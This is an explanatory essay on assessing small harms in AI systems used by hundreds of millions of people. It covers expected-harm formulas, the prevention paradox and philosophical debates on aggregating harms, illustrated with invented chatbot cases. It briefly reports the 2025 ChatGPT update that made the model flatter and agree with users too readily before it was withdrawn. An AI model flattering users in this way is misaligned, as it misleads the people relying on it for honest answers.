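# Small harms at population scale: how to assess risk in systems that most people use

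## What changes when one system carries a small harm to millions

Risk assessment means working out what harm a product or activity may do, how likely that harm is and what to do about it. Search engines, social platforms and AI chatbots pose a particular difficulty because one company may serve hundreds of millions of people with the same software. A harm that is rare or slight for any single user can then reach a great many people, often because of one decision by one team.

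Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that gravely harms one user in 100,000 over a year. If the chatbot has 10,000 users, the chance that the flaw harms anyone that year is a little under 10%. If it has 800 million users, the flaw harms about 8,000 people a year, even though each user's risk is the same. Philosophers, regulators and companies disagree about whether the larger number of victims should make the risk assessment stricter, and if so, why.

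### Terms and a formula

A *chokepoint system* is a single system that provides a service to a large share of a population, so one design choice reaches all of them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI adjusted the default personality of ChatGPT, its chatbot, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and "a single default can't capture every preference."

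*Reach* is the number or share of people exposed to a system in a given period. The number determines how many people a flaw will harm. The share better indicates how easily people can switch to an alternative and how much of a society the flaw affects. A homework assistant with two million users is small by number, but it may serve nearly every schoolchild in a small country.

The *harm rate* is the share of users, conversations or messages in which a given harm occurs, and the choice of unit greatly changes the figure. A person who sends 1,000 messages a year, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of harm, has a yearly risk of about one in 10,000. One harmful message in ten million can therefore describe the same risk as one harmed user in 10,000 per year, though it sounds far safer. Published figures come in both forms, as do OpenAI's estimates of how often ChatGPT users show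 signs of acute distress.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is for a person who suffers it, on whatever scale the assessor has chosen, such as hours, money or years of healthy life. *Expected harm* combines these quantities. It is the chance of a harm, times its severity, summed over everyone exposed:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here n is the number of people exposed, p₁ is the first person's chance of suffering the harm, and s₁ is how severe it would be for that person. If everyone faces the same chance and severity, the sum simplifies to n × p × s. The longer form allows for differences between people, who seldom face the same risk. A wrong dose of medicine, for instance, threatens a frail patient more than a healthy adult. The sum should also include only *attributable harm*, the part that would not have happened without the system. For example, some people who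 take a wrong dose after asking a chatbot would have got it wrong anyway.

Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so it doesn't show whether injuries happen separately or all at once. If each of 800 million users runs a separate one-in-100,000 chance of injury each year, the yearly number of injuries will almost always be within 300 of 8,000. If instead there is a one-in-100,000 chance each year that the system breaks and injures all 800 million together, the expected number is still 8,000, but an assessor could reasonably fear the shared breakdown far more. A *correlated failure* is one that harms many users together because they depend on the same component.

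### Three invented cases

People arguing about small harms at scale often fail to distinguish between a trivial harm that is certain to affect everyone, a small chance of grave harm to each person, and damage to something people share. Three invented cases, all involving an assistant with 800 million users, illustrate the differences.

In the first case, the delay, a new confirmation screen takes two minutes of every user's day. The harm is certain and, on any given day, trivial. Over a year each person loses about twelve hours, which may no longer be trivial, since few people would give up twelve hours at once without complaint. Across all users, the loss is roughly 1.1 million years of human time every year.

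In the dosage error, the assistant misstates the safe interval between doses of a common painkiller when a user words the question in one unusual way. Most people word it differently or check the packet, but each year one user in 100,000 follows the advice and suffers lasting liver damage. Every user starts the year with a risk that most people would ignore, and by the end of it about 8,000 particular people have suffered that damage.

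If liver damage takes ten years of healthy life from each of the 8,000 people injured by the advice, the dosage error causes a loss of 80,000 years. The delay from the confirmation screen adds up to 1.1 million years, so the formula rates it about fourteen times worse. An assessor can reply, surely correctly, that a minute of waiting is not as bad as a minute of lost life. But the delay still rates worse unless a minute of waiting counts for less than about 7% of a minute of lost life. Readers may conclude from this awkward result either that delays matter more than anyone thought or that the formula is flawed.

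In the closed newsroom case, the harm falls on whole towns. The assistant starts to answer questions about local affairs with short summaries of newspaper reports. The summaries are accurate and save each reader a click. But fewer people visit the newspapers' own sites, advertising income falls, and in several hundred towns the only paper closes. Councils there now award contracts without a reporter present. No user is injured on any particular day, and residents who have never used the assistant lose as much as those who use it daily.

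This is a *collective harm*, damage to a shared institution or condition that is more than the sum of harms to individuals. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats such harm as one of four marks of what it calls systemic risk, alongside the scale of the damage, its possible irreversibility and the complex links that let one failure set off others. The formula for expected harm is hard to apply to the closed newsroom because it requires each exposed person's chance of harm and the severity for that person, and there is no obvious way to get either from the loss of a newspaper.

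The case is invented, but it reflects a real worry. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is investigating whether AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, weaken media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how AlgorithmWatch obtained access for this work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

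### Why product review tends to miss the number of users

A team that finds a fault in its product ordinarily asks how bad one case would be and how often cases occur. Many teams plot the answers on a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, and use the cell where the fault falls to decide how urgently to fix it. Likelihood usually means a rate, such as cases per thousand users or per million uses. A fault that gravely harms one user in 100,000 therefore falls in the same cell whether the product has 10,000 users or 800 million.

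This causes no problem while the team is only ranking one product's faults against each other. If each fault threatens all users, multiplying every entry by the number of users leaves the order unchanged. The number matters when someone has to weigh a fault against a cost that does not grow with the user base. Suppose a repair costs $2 million. In the product with 10,000 users, where 0.1 injuries are expected a year, that is $20 million for each injury the repair prevents in its first year. In the service with 800 million users, it is $250 for each injury prevented.

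Benefits grow with the user base too. If a chatbot does a hundred times more good than harm for 10,000 people, it presumably does so for 800 million, so its size alone is a poor reason to withdraw it. This doesn't weaken the case for the $250 repair, because the service would still provide those benefits after the repair.

Testing before launch can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The team would need to test about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with hundreds of millions of users will pass that number very soon after release, so users are likely to encounter the fault before testers do.

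Measures of user satisfaction are not much help in detecting harm, because a rare harm barely changes an average and a slow one may not show up for months. In 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had become too flattering because the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Reviews also tend to cover one product at a time, while the cause of a fault may lie in something that many products share. Hacker and colleagues describe a leading language model whose biased outputs carry the same error into hiring, lending and content moderation, because hundreds of applications rely on it. Each firm that built on the model would see only its own cases, which might look tolerable, and nobody is responsible for adding up the cases across firms.

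### How concentrated use has become

The service with 800 million users is hypothetical, and fairly small by the standards of late 2026. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the beginning of December, up from a little over 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That is roughly one in seven people worldwide. A flaw that gravely harmed one in 100,000 of those users would harm 12,000 people.

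Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in late October that its chatbot app, Gemini, had passed one billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion users by the company's count in May (Fortune, 2026). Many of those people were only searching the web and did not set out to use an AI product.

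Companies count users differently. OpenAI publishes weekly users and Google publishes monthly users. The weekly count is stricter, because a person who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but only some weekly ones. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' claims with estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm that applies one method to every app. For May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, while Google was announcing 900 million for Gemini. An estimate of expected harm for Gemini would be about a quarter lower with Sensor Tower's figure than with Google's, though the uncertainty in harm rates for rare faults is often much larger than that.

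AI assistants' shares of use have moved differently from their numbers of users. The measurement firm Comscore tracked the prompts that Americans typed into seven assistants. According to Rijo, it found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error, but another data firm, Apptopia, found a similar shift. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, by Apptopia's figures, ChatGPT's share of the app market had dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%.

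ChatGPT lost market share while gaining users, so a flaw in it now affects more people even though it touches a smaller part of all chatbot use. An assessor who looks only at market share would conclude that the risk is shrinking. Chatbot use is now concentrated in a few systems, where it had nearly been concentrated in one, rather than spread among many small rivals. By Comscore's count, ChatGPT and Gemini together still handled 80% of American prompts in June, down from 87% in January.

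ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to a company declaration reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. That is about 35% of the EU's population and well above the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act's strictest duties can begin. ChatGPT's total reach is larger, since Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of the people who use the chatbot in the EU.

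App counts also leave out people who use a model through another company's product. Google sells other firms access to its models through programming interfaces, which Rijo reports were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute in autumn 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Nobody has published how many people account for that traffic.

### Four positions

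There are broadly four views on what to do with numbers like these. Under *full aggregation*, harms to different people can always be added, so enough small ones outweigh a grave one, and the delay may be worse than the dosage error. Under *limited aggregation*, harms can be added only when each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm on the other side, so the 8,000 damaged livers count together but no number of lost minutes can outweigh them. Others hold that wide reach changes the kind of harm, because a system that most people depend on can damage things they share, as in the closed newsroom, and adding up the harms to individuals misses that damage. Still others would reserve the strictest scrutiny for severe new capabilities, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, and leave common minor harms to ordinary product work and ordinary law, however many people they reach.

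## The case for adding small harms together

The formula for expected harm assumes full aggregation. Defenders of that view accept that, in the case of the confirmation screen, a million years of waiting spread over 800 million people can be worse than 8,000 damaged livers. Most people at first think that no amount of waiting could be that bad. The best argument for full aggregation is that this reaction contradicts other judgments they are unwilling to give up.

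### From headaches to a death

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, sets out to refute the claim that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. The argument climbs from the headache to the death in steps:

1. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Anyone who denies this has to say that one sprained ankle is worse than headaches for billions of people.
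2. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle.
3. The same is true of each more serious injury, up to something terrible but short of death, such as mutilation. Enough mutilations are worse than one death.
4. "Worse than" is transitive. So if enough fractures are worse than the mutilations, and the mutilations are worse than the death, the fractures are worse than the death too.
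5. So some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

A critic has to reject either one of the links in the chain or transitivity. The last link is the most likely candidate, since death may seem worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that the critic must then think it worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated. Rejecting an earlier link, such as the one between sprains and fractures, looks even less plausible.

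A defender of full aggregation should be ready to produce an actual chain of injuries that ends in death. It isn't enough that for each injury there is a worse one that many cases of the first can outweigh, because the injuries in such a chain might get worse forever without reaching death, as the series ½, ¾, ⅞, … never reaches 1.

The confirmation screen delays 100,000 users for each liver that the dosage error damages, and we can compare these harms through intermediate ones. Suppose that 20 broken legs are worse than one damaged liver, 50 people with a week of flu are worse off in total than one person with a broken leg, and 100 people who each lose twelve hours to waiting are worse off in total than one person with a week of flu. If these comparisons still hold when both sides are multiplied, then 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000 delayed users are worse than one damaged liver. A reader who disagrees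 can say which comparison is wrong, which is more useful than a general feeling that minutes don't matter.

Rejecting transitivity has a serious drawback, because it can leave no best option. Norcross imagines a driver on a runaway trolley who can steer it towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Then whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better. Similarly, a company ranking the faults in its product would have no worst fault to repair first.

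The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that "worse than" is not always transitive. Temkin compares two years of torture with four years of slightly milder pain, then eight years of something milder still, and so on down to a sore hangnail. Each step seems to make things worse, yet a life with the hangnail seems better than a life with the torture. Norcross points out that after about two dozen doublings the hangnail has lasted 32 million years. Two years of torture would take up the same share of a life that long as 2.6 minutes would of an eighty-year life. Nobody can picture a life of 32 million years, so intuitions about it are poor evidence. Intuitions about 800 million users are poor evidence for the same reason, though to a lesser degree.

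People already seem to make trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, but it would be inconvenient, and most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross looks for a difference that would excuse not having this limit but still condemn trading a life for relief from headaches, and finds none. A company might use several of the differences he considers to defend its own product. One is that nobody can identify the victims, but a governor who bombs a ruined city without knowing who is still alive in it acts as badly as one who first lists the survivors' names. Another is that drivers chose the risk, but children riding with them didn't choose it.

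Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion in two steps. First, one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five of them would die on average. Second, the five million running that risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours. So one death is better than five million such headaches. People who judge a risk by each person's chances beforehand will resist the first step, because each of the five million has only a weak objection to a one-in-a-million risk.

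Another argument comes from repeated choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered the view that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) explains that if we make this choice often enough, everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a million people face it a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time. Always choosing the year gives each person one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives each person 999,999 extra minutes, or about 1.9 years. A company that makes hundreds of design decisions about the same users is in a similar position. The argument is weaker when the grave harm keeps falling on the same few people, such as frail patients, because the minutes saved elsewhere may never make up for their loss.

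### Most cases can come from people at low risk

Public health provides a more practical reason to add up small risks of grave but rare harms. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the births and so accounted for about half of the cases. Rose used the term *prevention paradox* to describe the result that a measure that does a population a lot of good may offer very little to each person who takes part.

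Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Ten thousand are vulnerable and have a 5% chance each year of some serious harm from using it, so about 500 are harmed each year. The other 990,000 have a 0.2% chance, so about 1,980 are harmed. A vulnerable user is 25 times as likely to be harmed as an ordinary one, but ordinary users account for about 80% of the cases.

If the company found and fully protected every vulnerable user, it would prevent 500 of the 2,480 cases. If it changed a default setting in a way that cut everyone's risk by a third, it would prevent about 827. Any default that cuts everyone's risk by more than about a fifth prevents more cases than perfect protection of vulnerable users, and real protection is seldom close to perfect. A system that detects 60% of vulnerable users and halves their risk would prevent 150 cases, about the same number as a default that cut everyone's risk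 by 6%.

In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years. They found that most future dementia cases will arise among people at normal risk, and that most people at high risk did not develop dementia in that time. They concluded that programmes aimed only at high-risk groups are unlikely to reduce dementia much across the population.

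Whether Rose's lesson applies depends on how concentrated the risk is. In the invented chatbot, if ordinary users had a 0.02% risk instead of 0.2%, they would suffer only 198 cases, and perfect protection of vulnerable users would prevent 72% of the total. The two groups contribute equally when the ordinary risk is about 0.05%. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, similarly finds that when many cases of a disease arise in a high-risk group, targeting that group can be more efficient. A company therefore needs both harm rates before it can choose between protecting vulnerable users and reducing the risk for everyone, and often it should do both. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* calls for a balance between measures for the whole population and protection for susceptible people.

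Changing a default also exposes everyone to its side effects. *Combating Disease Mongering* says people have accepted Rose's argument but forgotten the warning about side effects that he gave with it. If the new default harmed one user in 1,000 in an equally serious way, it would cause about 1,000 cases while preventing 827.

Even when the population measure is clearly better, few people may support it. An ordinary user whose yearly risk falls from 0.2% to 0.13% will not notice. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, which comes from the intuitive appeal of concentrating on the people who seem most likely to benefit. Companies may feel the same pull, since a tool that detects users in crisis is easier to show people than a slightly more cautious default.

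Rose's arithmetic supports less than Norcross's chain does. It counts only serious harms, which even someone who accepts only limited aggregation can add together. By this arithmetic, the company should change the default when many ordinary users face small risks of grave harm. The arithmetic doesn't apply to the confirmation screen, where nobody suffers grave harm.

### Many torturers, or one operator

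Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argues that harms can count even when they are too small for the person affected to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers in the Bad Old Days each had one victim. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, the victim ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

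If an act cannot be wrong because of effects that nobody notices, then none of these Harmless Torturers does wrong, which is absurd. Parfit offers two possible explanations of why they act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of pain. The other is that each is wrong to join a group that together causes great suffering.

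The explanation that adds up tiny amounts requires that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit defends this with a case about thirst. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men share it equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose that, once a man has a tenth of a pint, he can't notice another thousandth, and that what he can't notice can't relieve his thirst. Then each pint from the 101st to the thousandth does nothing for his thirst, so the full pint he ends up with relieves it no better than the first tenth did. Since that is false, either some benefits are too small to notice or "at least as bad as" is not transitive for pains.

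Small chances raise a similar issue, which Parfit thinks is easier to settle because nobody can plausibly say that a small chance is no chance. If 100 nuclear reactors each had 100 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the operators would run that risk a million times in 100 days. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the likelihood and effects of failures, handles supposedly imperceptible harms better than Parfit's account does.

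Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, withdrew the appeal to groups and relied entirely on what each act does. One reason was the case of the Single Torturer, who presses the button on a day when the other torturers are absent and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The effect on the victims is the same as on an ordinary day, and Parfit could not see why it should matter morally whether the rest of their pain comes from other torturers or from nature. Many people disagree and think the Single Torturer does nothing wrong.

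The operator of a chokepoint system is in a different position from any of these torturers. The comparison depends on how many agents contribute to a harm and how many people receive it.

| Case | Who acts | Who is affected | What changes if one agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Old Days | 1,000 torturers, each with a separate victim | 1,000 victims | One victim escapes severe pain |
| Harmless Torturers | 1,000 torturers together | 1,000 victims | Nobody notices a difference |
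| Single Torturer | One torturer | 1,000 victims already in pain | Nobody notices a difference |
| Confirmation screen | One company | 800 million users | Every user regains about twelve hours a year |

The company with the confirmation screen controls the whole effect and could end it with one decision, much as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. It therefore can't say "I make no difference", as a Harmless Torturer can. Kagan (2011) describes cases like the torturers' as apparently a problem even for consequentialists, because enough people acting in a certain way makes things bad, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. The company may still argue that users would have waited just as long with a rival's product, but that is a claim about attributable harm, and the company would need evidence for it.

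Losing this excuse doesn't settle how bad the delay is. Parfit's victims end the day in severe pain however the torturers organise their work, whereas each user loses twelve hours over a year. For harms that seem too dispersed to matter, Parfit suggests imagining that each agent does the same total harm to one person. A driver who won't fix a polluting exhaust should imagine one neighbour breathing all the extra pollution. The test is fair when many drivers pollute, because each resident breathes the same air either way. But concentrating one company's delay on a few people would ruin their lives, which changes how the harm is distributed as well as how it is caused. So anyone who uses the torturers to condemn the confirmation screen still needs something like Norcross's chain. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* leaves open whether doing a negligible harm to each of many people could ever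 be as seriously wrong as doing a substantial harm to one.

### When no single agent is responsible

In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) defines an aggregative harm as a bad outcome of many acts that nobody intentionally coordinates. It is *essentially* aggregative if the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm in the separate acts. Gentrification is an example. No single affluent newcomer prices the older residents out, and there seems to be nothing wrong with moving to a cheaper area, yet people lose their homes and the shops they rely on. It is hard to say who is responsible or who ought to have acted differently.

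Asking people to hold back individually is an unreliable remedy. Kahn imagines a lake into which 20 people release chemical A, 30 release B and 40 release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they form a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's 1984 principle, blame falls on the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths, which is the 20 people with chemical A. If even one of them releases A anyway, the gas still forms. It also seems unfair to single out those 20 when the others are connected to the deaths in much the same way. Kahn prefers a wider duty of restraint when harm is imminent and, for the longer term, a duty to help create institutions that can govern everyone's conduct.

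Unlike these scattered contributors, a company can already make a single decision and carry it out. Kahn notes that a collective agent that causes harm can probably be held responsible, though how far that responsibility passes to its members is disputed. Nobody needs to set up a new institution before asking the company to remove the confirmation screen.

Responsibility for the newsroom's closure is less clear. The assistant's summaries drew readers away, but in a real town the paper may also have lost its classified advertising to websites and its younger readers to social platforms. That would be what Kahn calls a compound case, in which different kinds of factor produce the harm together. The same problem arises if 30 services each take two minutes of a person's day. The person loses an hour, but every company can truthfully call its own share small. Full aggregation can count that hour,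 but no company will find it by reviewing only its own service.

### Effects that fade or cancel out

Multiplying a small effect by a large number assumes that the effect is the same each time, and often it isn't. Parfit allows that each further act may do less than the one before, or nothing at all. Once the water cart is full, for example, another pint is wasted. Users may also get used to a nuisance. If they learn to get through the confirmation screen in 20 seconds a day instead of two minutes, the yearly loss falls from 1.1 million years to about 185,000, and an estimate based on the first day would be six times too high. Norcross recognizes this problem and stipulates that the person with the hangnail never gets used to it.

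A change can also harm some users and help others. If a new feed makes half of its users slightly more anxious and the other half slightly less, an assessor who adds up only the increases will report a large harm even though average anxiety has not changed. Only large experiments can show whether a tiny average effect is real.

Tiny effects can add up across a population even when most people lose nothing. Suppose people are walking to a station where trains leave every ten minutes, and something delays each of them by one second. Almost all of them catch the train they would have caught anyway, but about one in 600 just misses it and waits ten minutes, or 600 seconds, for the next. The average loss is therefore still one second. Among a million such travellers, about 1,700 would miss a train.

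These examples show how careless multiplication can go wrong, but all of them are consistent with full aggregation. Assessors can avoid these errors by measuring the effect over months instead of on the first day, subtracting the gains, and checking for thresholds like the train's departure. The corrected total will sometimes be close to zero.

### Small benefits have to count too

If small harms add up, so do small benefits, and enough of those benefits can justify a grave harm. Many people find this the hardest part of full aggregation to accept, and T. M. Scanlon's transmitter room case is the best-known objection to it.

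The dosage error shows that adding harms together can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. Users lose 80,000 years of healthy life to it each year. Suppose the only way to prevent it is a safety notice that takes up some of everyone's time. Spread over 800 million people, 80,000 years is about 53 minutes each per year, or just under nine seconds a day. If a minute of waiting were as bad as a minute of lost life, the company should leave the error in place whenever the notice took longer than that. If waiting is only 1% as bad, which seems closer to the truth, the notice could take up to about 14 minutes a day. But full aggregation still implies that, if the notice is long enough, 8,000 people should suffer liver damage to save everyone else time.

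Defenders can reply that every society sets such limits, for example on its roads, and that refusing to set one is unworkable. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, examines attempts to avoid these sums by asking which principles each person could reasonably reject. If people judge a principle knowing how things will turn out for them, anyone who will be seriously injured can reject almost any principle that permits risk, so almost all ordinary activity becomes impermissible. If they know only their chances, they will mostly choose whatever has the best expected results, which is still aggregation. Fried concludes that ordinary risky conduct can be regulated only by trade-offs in which small benefits to many people may justify a risk of serious harm to one.

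As with the $250 repair, though, benefits that users would keep once the fault is fixed don't belong in the comparison. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar test when it decides whether a business practice is unfair to consumers. It considers whether the benefits that the practice itself produces outweigh the injury. If engineers can correct the dosage advice without showing anyone a notice, there are hardly any small benefits to weigh against the harm.

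## The case against adding trivial harms, and why small risks of grave harm differ

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon uses the transmitter room case to argue that some harms are too slight to add up against a grave one. Jones, who works at a television station, has had an accident among the transmission equipment and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup football match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are.

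Scanlon is a contractualist. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists hold that an action is right only if we can justify it to every individual, so they compare people's complaints one at a time. Jones can complain of agony, while each viewer can complain at most of missing part of a match, and that complaint is no stronger because other viewers are missing it too.

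Defenders of full aggregation can reply that the viewers' disappointment is real, so enough of it must matter. Their opponents usually answer that nobody experiences the total. C. S. Lewis observed that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room has a pain twice as bad. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, notes that Lewis went too far in concluding that the universe can never contain more suffering than one person can bear. Steuwer gives a more modest example, in which parents may move to the city so that their disabled child can have an arduous treatment, provided the child gains more than it loses. If the treatment helps one child and the move burdens another, the same sum no longer settles whether the parents may move. Philosophers call this difference between one life and several the *separateness of persons*.

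John Taurek went further than Scanlon and argued in 1977 that the numbers never count. On his view, if five people are stranded on one rock and one person on another, their greater number gives a rescuer no reason to go to the five first. Few philosophers accept this. It would mean that sparing a million people a broken left leg is no more important than sparing one person two broken legs.

### Which claims count

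Limited aggregation lies between Taurek's view and full aggregation. Its most popular version is the Aggregate Relevant Claims View, which Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, introduced to explain a pair of common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, sets out the view in four steps:

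1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and the claim is as strong as the harm is bad.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim competing with it. Otherwise we ignore it.
4. We add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and choose the action that satisfies the most.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that death counts as 100, a lost arm as 10 and a headache as 0.001, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Suppose also that we can either save one person's life or cure a billion headaches. The headaches total a million, far more than 100, but each is only a hundred-thousandth as bad as the death, so we discard them all at step 3 and save the life. Now suppose we can either save the life or save eleven people from losing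 an arm. Each lost arm is a tenth as bad as the death, so we count them all. Their total of 110 outweighs the death, so we save the arms.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes a test for where the line should fall. We should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wanting to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most of us could understand someone who kept her own arm at the cost of a stranger's life, but not someone who let the stranger die to avoid a headache. The test doesn't yield a precise threshold, and people will disagree about cases near the line.

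Limited aggregation can also be used to resist Norcross's chain from headaches to a death. Its supporters can agree that enough lost fingers are worse than a lost arm, and enough lost arms are worse than a death, but still deny that any number of lost fingers is worse than a death. They can say the same about the chain from the confirmation screen through flu and broken legs to liver damage. The drawback is a cycle like the one that left the trolley driver with no best track. The lost fingers are worse than the lost arms, the lost arms are worse than the death, and the death is worse than the lost fingers.

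### When the harm is only a risk

The four steps assume that we know what will happen to each person. But with a fault such as the dosage error, the company knows only that each user has a small chance of injury. Philosophers disagree about how strong a claim such a chance gives a person, and a case by Johann Frick, which Rüger discusses, illustrates the disagreement.

A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The *paralysing vaccine* saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The *unreliable vaccine* gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The *selective vaccine* fully protects 999,000 children and fails for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

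Frick takes an *ex ante* view, on which a child's complaint depends on that child's chances before anyone acts. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the unreliable one 9.99. A guardian thinking of only one child would choose the unreliable vaccine. Since every child is in the same position, Frick thinks we should choose it for all of them, even though about 1,000 will die. On this view, the selective vaccine is unacceptable because 1,000 known children can each complain of certain death.

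On the *ex post* view, we ask what complaint the worst-off person will have once the outcome occurs. We don't know which children the unreliable vaccine will fail, but it is practically certain to fail at least one. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so Scanlon's contractualism, as he first set it out, favours the paralysing vaccine. Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his mind, crediting Frick. Rüger and Michael Otsuka still defend versions of the ex post view.

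The vaccine example makes the ex post view look worse than it needs to. Scanlon and Frick compare individual complaints without adding them up. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can count a paralysed leg as relevant to a death, and a million paralysed legs would then easily outweigh 1,000 deaths. An ex post view combined with limited aggregation could therefore favour the unreliable vaccine too.

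Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view uses a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and the villain will either shoot the person in it or fire at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently disfigure them. Disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we must save her. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be the one in ordinary glass, so each has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view we should now let the person in the ordinary box die, but Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change anything.

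An operator of a large system could exploit this feature of the ex ante view. If a fault will injure particular users, their complaints become strong only once the company knows who they are, so the company would have a reason not to find out. But Frick limits the excuse to cases where identifying the victims would be impossible or unreasonably expensive.

### Eight million small chances against a hundred certain deaths

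Francis tests both views with a case in which eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance of all being killed together, while a hundred Texans face certain death. We can remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans, but not both. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average, eight times as many as saving the Texans, so a straightforward supporter of full aggregation would protect New York.

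On the standard ex ante view, each New Yorker's claim is only a ten-thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death, or 0.01 on the scale above against a Texan's 100. That makes each of the eight million claims irrelevant, so we save the Texans. The most common ex post views lead to the same choice for a different reason. There is a 99.99% chance that no New Yorker dies, so even the worst-off New Yorker's complaint is heavily discounted. Francis notes that Otsuka might disagree, because he gives weight to the expected number of victims.

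On these ex post views, a small chance of injuring every user at once creates only weak complaints, whereas separate injuries create strong ones, even if the expected number of injuries is the same. This result is awkward for anyone who worries about correlated failure.

Francis rejects the ex ante view because of how it treats unidentified victims. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Frick accepts that the ex ante view sometimes goes too far. He would save one trapped miner rather than reduce the risk to 100 others, even if reducing the risk would save two lives on average. But he would reduce the risk if it would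 save 20 lives on average among 1,000 others. In such cases he appeals to a further concern for people's well-being. Francis replies that if this concern can settle such cases without also leading us to prevent many headaches rather than a death, it is hard to see why we still need the ex ante view.

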